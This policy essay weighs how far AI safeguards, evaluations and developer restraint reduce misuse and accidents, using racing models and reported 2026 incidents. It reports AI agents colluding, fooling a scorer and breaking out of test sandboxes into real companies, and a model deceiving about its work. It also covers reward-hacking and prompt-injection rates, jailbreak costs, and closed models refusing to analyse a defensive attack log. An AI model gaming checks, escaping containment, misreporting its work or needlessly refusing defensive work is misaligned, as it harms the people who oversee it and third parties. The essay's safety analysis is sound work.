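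### Deliberate removal and accidental damage

All of these attacks require someone who wants to remove the safeguards, and most people who download a model don't want to. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to sort its records gains nothing by making it less honest or more reckless, so it will probably leave the model's alignment alone. Even the 13 million downloads of altered models are a poor guide to the number of criminals, because some users only want fewer pointless refusals, like the ones that hindered Hugging Face's security team in July.

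However, honest users can damage safeguards by accident. The hospital might fine-tune the model on its own records to make it more useful. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning could undo a model's safeguards even when nobody intended it to, and O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this for some newer protections. When they fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the biological knowledge. The problem isn't confined to open weights, since several such studies used the fine-tuning services that companies offer for closed models.

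*Beyond the Binary* adds that standard tests may not reveal the damage. A company that adapts a model would therefore be wise to repeat the developer's safety tests afterwards, which it can do only if the developer has published them. It should also check where its copy came from, because open-weight models often pass through several people or organizations, and any of them can add a hidden behavior.

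Suppose 1,000 companies use an open-weight model, 400 of them fine-tune it, and 100 of those ruin its safeguards in the process. The developer's work still protects the other 900 companies against accidents, which is close to the summation case. But a criminal who wants to misuse the model needs only one altered copy, so the 900 intact copies are no obstacle. Training an open-weight model to behave well therefore protects much more against misalignment than against misuse.

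### A lasting protection beside an unprotected model

Even if a developer finds a way to leave a dangerous ability out of its model for good, attackers who can download a comparable model with that ability will use that one instead, and the developer's effort will hardly reduce misuse. The effort prevents misuse only when the developer's model would otherwise have been the best one available for the attackers' purpose.

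Moonshot's aim fits this reasoning. When it introduced K3.1 Pro, it said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model overall, but Z.ai had published its security specialist, GLM-5.3, about two months earlier. Moonshot therefore kept something from attackers only if the unrestricted K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3, which they already had. Moonshot's internal scores can't settle this, but an outside evaluator could by trying to restore any missing skill and then running GLM-5.3 and both the released and unrestricted versions of K3.1 Pro on the same test.

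Leaving a dangerous ability out of an open model delays attackers when that model is ahead of other open models. In the worked example, followers without safeguards arrived three months after the leader, and the leader's safeguards removed 7.5% of the hazard under the weakest-link rule. Suppose the first follower to reach the dangerous ability leaves it out of its published model, and the next one needs another three months. Attackers then wait six months, and the leader's safeguards remove 15% of the hazard. A partial removal like Moonshot's, or one that an attacker could reverse in a few weeks, would help less. But the example shows that a follower's choice can double the effect of a closed leader's spending, so the leader has a good reason to publish its filtering methods and help followers use them.

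## Does harm come from the least guarded model or the most capable one?

How much Moonshot's limits on K3.1 Pro reduce hacking depends on which models attackers use. Accidents don't involve anyone choosing a model to cause harm, so the answer for misuse may be wrong for misalignment. Hacking and biological weapons also need separate answers, because defenders can repair some software in weeks but may need years to protect people against a new virus.

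### The attacker's choice of models

The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

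Some closed models also have weak safeguards. In July 2026, FAR AI tested four closed models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable ways past a model's safeguards that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found hundreds in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost an attacker $58 for Grok, under $300 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for either of the other two.

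If all four models were equally useful for a crime, an attacker would choose Grok, the cheapest to break at $58. Anthropic and OpenAI could double the cost of breaking their models without changing what the attacker pays. But if xAI brought Grok up to Gemini's level, the cheapest option would cost up to five times as much. FAR AI thinks weaker developers can catch up, because defenses already exist for every weakness it found. The strongest safeguards took more than a year of investment, but other developers can now copy them, so the leaders' spending may have made safety cheaper for everyone else.

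These dollar figures are rough. They assume an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR AI's own tools. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of jailbreaks tenfold. There is also a limit to what better closed models can achieve, because once an open-weight model is good enough for the crime, the attacker can remove its refusals in minutes without needing to jailbreak Grok.

### Whether attackers switch

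Developers of well-guarded models still report plenty of misuse, so attackers don't always move to the least guarded model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in one year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, when attackers could also download capable open-weight models. A Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used Claude to break into companies and steal their customers' data.

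Google has seen attackers go to some trouble to use closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how attackers get anonymous access to premium services through middlemen and automated registration. In February, Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers advertised it as an independent model, actually ran on jailbroken commercial models. The sellers probably would have used a free downloadable model if one had worked as well for them.

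Ability is probably part of the reason. GLM-5.2 did well on short hacking tasks, but in AISI's 32-step simulated attack it kept pace with Opus 4.6 only through step 11 and then stalled. Most of the operations in Anthropic's report used AI to carry out or direct the attack, and a model that can sustain a long task is more useful for that. However, attackers also used Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, so some of them clearly didn't need the best model available.

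A hosted model is also more convenient because it needs only an account. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so running it privately takes serious hardware. No phone could run it, but PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that Google analyzed, sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's small hosted models and acts on the reply.

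Open-weight models should be cheaper for attackers who pay for access. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. But for someone with a stolen access key, the well-guarded model may be cheaper. One of the ShinyHunters-linked criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. Google also describes groups that avoid paying by cycling through free-trial accounts.

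All this evidence comes from companies that can see only their own customers. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because it runs the model itself. Nobody can count the crimes people plan with downloaded models. Investigators also may not be able to tell from an attack which model was used. Google was highly confident that AI had helped criminals exploit a previously unknown software flaw, but could say only that the model probably wasn't Gemini.

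The threat reports show that many attackers use closed models, but not what share of attackers do, or what they do after a ban. Suppose a developer stops 90 of 100 attackers and 60 of those carry on with another model. Its safeguards have then prevented 30 attacks, which is fewer than the 90 the developer might claim but more than the zero that the futility argument implies. That number will probably fall as open-weight models get better at long tasks and easier to run.

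Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce how much these models can help a hacker. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 was public for less than three months of the period. It also passes some hacking requests to Opus, so people who tried to use it for hacking may have ended up using the weaker model.

Monitoring can help even when attackers later switch models, because the information gathered about them stays useful. Anthropic shared what it learned about these groups with authorities and other companies, where appropriate.

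### Accidents at the leading companies

The best-known misalignment incidents of 2026 came from leading developers' own systems. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran many copies of these models as agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

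OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its public products so that its tests would measure the models' full ability. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious network activity to one of these tests and decided not to stop it. On July 5, they shut down an internal software server after finding that agents had taken control of it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents began exploiting another flaw to reach the internet. More caution at OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

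Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests that the company believed had no internet access. In the worst, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online while AISI was testing it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

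These cases don't show that careful developers build the most dangerous systems, because leading companies probably run more hacking tests and look harder for accidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases, while a developer that keeps no such records would have nothing to disclose. Still, capability clearly mattered at OpenAI, where the agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws, and a weaker model might have failed to get out.

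Missing safeguards mattered too. Anthropic says the hacking filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The harm came from some of the most capable models while their developers had deliberately switched off protections. A developer can fix this without other developers' help, and an attacker can't undo the fix by downloading somebody else's model.

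### How far training changes behavior

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most.

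The attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to cheat on a test, so cheating can be more harmful than it sounds. Models vary widely in how much they cheat, and some of the most capable were also among the most honest, which is good evidence that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of high ability.

The ranking depends on the danger, though. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports success rates of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, and the next lowest was 39% (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

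Comparing finished models can't show which training choices made the difference, but Anthropic's follow-up to its incidents provides some evidence. In a simulation modeled on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training made a model less likely to explain away evidence that conflicted with what it was doing. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behavior on the real internet might differ.

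In an invented example, three companies' models each handle a million tasks and cheat on 1%, 10% and 60% of them. The most careful company would prevent 10,000 cases of cheating by eliminating it from its own model, but 59,000 by instead winning 100,000 tasks from the least careful company. Where harm adds up across developers, a safe product can therefore do much of its good by replacing unsafe ones. The same reasoning gives the displacement argument some force, because harm increases when a careful developer loses customers to a careless one.

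A falling rate of bad behavior doesn't guarantee less harm, because each failure may do more damage. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, but said its greater capability also made it better at working around restrictions. The Decoder reports that AISI makes a similar point about cheating in hacking tests, where the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same. If the rate halves while the average failure becomes three times as damaging, the expected harm rises by half.

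### Repairing software and answering attacks

The most capable hacking model can also protect people, as Mythos Preview did when Anthropic gave defenders early access. Z.ai tried a shorter version of this with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company let vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before publishing the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organizations to register for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to find some flaws, but it is very little time to get repairs installed. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

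Many attacks don't depend on an unknown flaw, either. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters used a program to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. That search, together with one for stolen GitHub access tokens, gave the criminal a way into most of the companies in the confirmed breaches. Defenders could run the same search first, but they would have to repeat it as people publish new apps.

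Detecting malicious software is harder still, because the attacker can respond. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognized its programs, then rebuild any that the products caught. A new detection rule might therefore work only briefly. Defenders need more than a single head start, because they have to keep up with the attackers' model continually.

Once an attack is under way, defenders need a model that won't refuse to analyze it. Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents, but closed models refused to work on it because it contained real attack commands. With GLM-5.2, the staff did in hours what would usually take days. GLM-5.2 was less capable than the best models but more useful here because it didn't refuse. It also ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen passwords in the log never left the company's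 systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Closed developers that want to offer security teams looser filters would also have to approve those teams well before an attack, because attacks can now move very fast. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig had just documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack.

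### Biology

Defense against a new virus is much slower. Amodei's best-case example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried Covid vaccines into use, and he still describes such a defense as taking several years. A better AI model might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. Much therefore depends on keeping real help away from attackers.

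It is uncertain how much AI models help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of tasks. A lack of practical skill may have held them back more than a lack of information. If so, neither the most capable model of that time nor the least guarded one would have made many novices capable of bioterrorism.

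The trial is less reassuring about 2026. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By June 2026, anyone could download a more capable model than the ones the novices had used.

Experts are a concern as well as novices. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says the cases in Anthropic's September report involved scientific researchers. Researchers may already have the laboratory skills that novices lack, so missing knowledge could be a bigger obstacle for them. They may also find it easier to get an open-weight model running. A refusal from Claude might therefore only delay an expert, while stopping a beginner who probably would have failed anyway.

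### Which rule fits which risk

On present evidence, the risks divide roughly as follows.

| Risk or defense | Closest case | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for hacking | Between summation and weakest link | Most banned attackers soon continue with an open-weight model (weakest link), or most give up (summation) |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Weakest link, once an unguarded model gives real help | New trials find that only the best closed models help, or that no model does |
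| Accidents by AI systems | Summation | A failure in one company's system regularly spreads to many others |
| An AI system seizing power | Weakest link among systems strong enough to try | Aligned systems prove able to contain misaligned ones (best shot) |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Best shot | Most damage turns out to come from stolen passwords or repairs that nobody installed |
| Protecting people against a new virus | Best shot for the vaccine's design, but not for its production and delivery | Countries can make and distribute a vaccine within a few months |

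For biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models and harmless stand-in tasks. One group would use the best closed model with its safeguards, another would use an open-weight model without refusals, and a third would have no AI. If the open-weight group did much better than the other two, the least guarded model would be the main concern. A smaller trial with trained biologists would show whether the answer differs for them.

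For hacking, the most useful evidence would be a record of which models attackers use. Security companies that investigate break-ins often recover the attackers' programs, and some of these show which model they call, as PROMPTSPY did. If investigators published yearly counts that included open-weight models and cases where they couldn't identify the model, researchers could see whether attackers were leaving closed models as the open ones improved.

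## Is restraint matched or exploited?

When one developer slows down or adds a protection, its rivals can match it or use the time to get ahead. If they match it, its spending raises the lowest level of protection among developers as well as its own. If they get ahead, the result is the displacement that Anthropic feared. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically, and several leading companies faced it publicly in the autumn of 2026.

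### A race in which only the winner's care counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, and the winner may be neither the most careful team nor the least careful.

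The teams also differ from pure profit-seekers in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that none of n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also makes its own victory riskier by ε, and it wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

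| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

In this example, risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they know. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team, divided by e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The example expresses the displacement argument mathematically, since the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be.

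Adding teams can lower the risk. When skill matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 8) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 1.6% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

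The main weakness of this model for this question is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can set an example or respond to one. Real AI companies release new systems every few months and watch what the others do.

### Holding back without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk never falls as the firm moves further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until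 then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth they lose by holding back. Two racing firms advance faster than two that keep to the speed of safety, by 1 − g, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms do better by racing, even if they trust each other. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its own growth slows while its rival's advances still reduce its profits. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing forever against a racing rival is no longer worthwhile.

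With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard here is the constant rate that would harm a racing firm as much as the changing rate it faces.

| Hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

The middle region resembles the weakest-link game because both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing when it finds the rival still racing. The failed attempt at cooperation costs the leader fairly little, lowering its expected profits by about 1.5% compared with racing throughout, though this figure comes from assumed inputs.

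When the firms do settle on pacing, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops. The follower adds no danger as it catches up, even though it seems to be exploiting the leader, because only the most advanced firm's position creates risk. Once it has caught up, it has as much reason to hold back as the leader. The leader gives up its advantage and gets a rival that will slow down with it. But capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so a leader that would have to wait years for safety to catch up prefers to race.

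Faster safety research makes pacing easier. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 halves both cutoffs, and racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, but a leader that publishes useful safety research might raise it. Publishing would then make rivals more willing to hold back, and would also make safe systems cheaper for them to build.

Other theorists disagree about how much a shared danger restrains competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race no matter how large the potential catastrophe, because the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Much depends on whether the first firm can gain an unbeatable lead. A company that expects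 automated AI research to provide one has little reason to let a rival catch up.

### What rivals can see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret for a time L before releasing them. If one firm secretly races while its rival moves only as fast as safety progresses, the racing firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. If g is 1/2 and the secrecy lasts six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the secrecy is short enough. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it by reporting progress before release.

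This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals raises the danger. Their teams cannot respond to what they learn, so the information only shows the leader how little care it can take and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back partly because a rival would notice cheating and start racing. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms as long as both expect many more rounds of releases.

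### A third developer that does not care

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms lose everything in a disaster. Suppose they keep to the speed of safety, with g at 1/2, while a third developer that is indifferent to the danger starts six months of full-speed work behind them and races. It gains six months of progress on them each year, so it catches up after one year. Until then it adds no risk in the model. Afterwards it is the most advanced developer, and the risk depends on it alone. The first two firms can't restrain it by threatening to race, and they gain nothing by holding back, so they race too. Because they expect this, pacing themselves is worth less to them from the start.

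A third developer that depends on copying the leaders is less of a threat, because it slows down when they do. But an open-weight model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can be dangerous even when it is behind the leaders, if attackers use it for something that society isn't prepared for. The assumption that only the frontier matters therefore fits the risk of a system that might seize power better than it fits the risk of misuse.

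The leaders also can't easily tell an indifferent follower from a cooperative one, because both race while they are behind and behave differently only once they have caught up.

### Evaluators, as promised and as delivered

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories said each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

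In the clearest case of one company matching another, Altman answered Amodei's September promise on embedded evaluators by saying "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. He was explicitly responding to Anthropic, so the second promise was not a coincidence.

Keeping the promise was harder. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published a letter against such commercial ties. On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions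 of matters such as customer data. But according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR was the only evaluator in the top of three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives them access based on what it thinks each evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz later concluded that Anthropic wasn't giving evaluators everything it had promised either.

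OpenAI made the same promise as Anthropic within days but adopted only part of Anthropic's practice. By November it also had another reason to act, since the White House Accord called for outside auditors, and OpenAI cited the Accord rather than Altman's pledge. Admitting a few evaluators is also a much smaller burden than slowing down, so this case is weak evidence about whether rivals would match a delay.

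### The Astra model that OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On September 28, it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

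Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back new Opus- and Mythos-level models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, six weeks after the cancellation.

This may not have been exploitation, because OpenAI may not have been exercising restraint. Altman said the cancellation was part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further. By early December, Gray Swan had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic may also have planned its own release well before September 28.

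The training pause is a better example of restraint. OpenAI says it accepted a competitive disadvantage, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. But it was responding to a failure in its own systems, which gave it a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In February, Semafor reported an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January without asking its rivals to do the same. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on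 safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, but the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This is because, as Lifland stresses, Anthropic is delaying one training run, not stopping its research. Staff and existing models can keep improving the company's methods during the delay, and the next model will presumably benefit.

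Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones. The wait slows the research itself, and the delays accumulate because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

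In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait per generation absurdly short. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, which he calls optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

Anthropic's delay is a poor test of how rivals respond to restraint, because its effect is small. If it sets Anthropic back only a few days, rivals have little to exploit or match. Anthropic may lose more from postponing releases, because customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. The security work could also matter more than the delay, since it could keep followers that would otherwise steal Anthropic's methods further behind.

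Anthropic had commercial reasons too. Preventing theft of its models protects its most valuable property, and it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited Reuters in reporting that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence about motives, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

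Rivals kept releasing models around the same time. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Neither company could have built its model in response to the delay.

### The law against agreeing

In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

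The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, because each holds back for its own reasons after watching the other. American courts generally don't treat such parallel behavior as illegal by itself, but a company that says it is slowing down because a rival did may give evidence to people who allege an agreement. Mowshowitz had this problem in mind when he suggested that Anthropic hold models back without announcing it. However, rivals can't respond to restraint if they can't see it.

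Mowshowitz points out that companies don't have an antitrust problem when a law or lawsuit requires them to act together. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, OpenAI said it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

### Reactions in China

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The suspicion is understandable, because the proposal called for coordinating with China while continuing to limit its supply of chips. A Chinese official could read it as an offer to slow down together and a plan to slow China down regardless. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

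A newspaper's editorial position is a poor guide to what developers will do. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, and Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Both steps had drawbacks for the companies, but neither is known to have been a response to American restraint. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to cooperate a little. Amodei welcomed White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

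The AI Futures Project proposes a much larger first move. Lifland says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei estimates the American lead at six to 12 months, which limits how long the first pause could last. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the plan works if Chinese leaders fear a disaster enough to hold back once they have caught up. Otherwise, the United States loses its lead without getting a slowdown in return.

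### Telling a response from a coincidence

Companies that slow down around the same time may be reacting to the same events rather than to each other. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. If they all did, their precautions would look coordinated even if none of them cared what the others were doing. OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on superintelligence hours after Amodei's November essay, but that day was also ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, which may explain the timing.

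A developer changing its plans when a rival does would be better evidence. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay. If it extends the delay and OpenAI or Google then postpones a scheduled training run, that would suggest matching, especially if the run goes ahead once Anthropic resumes. If a rival instead moves a run forward or buys extra computing power because Anthropic is waiting, that would be exploitation. A release that was already scheduled would be evidence of neither.

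Outsiders can't see these schedules. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's complaint that a company slowing down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word of a text. This could reveal changes of pace, but the company's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

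METR may be best placed to find out whether restraint is matched or exploited, because it now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If both allowed it, METR could record each company's training plans before and after the other announced a delay, and publish whether the plans had changed without revealing their contents.
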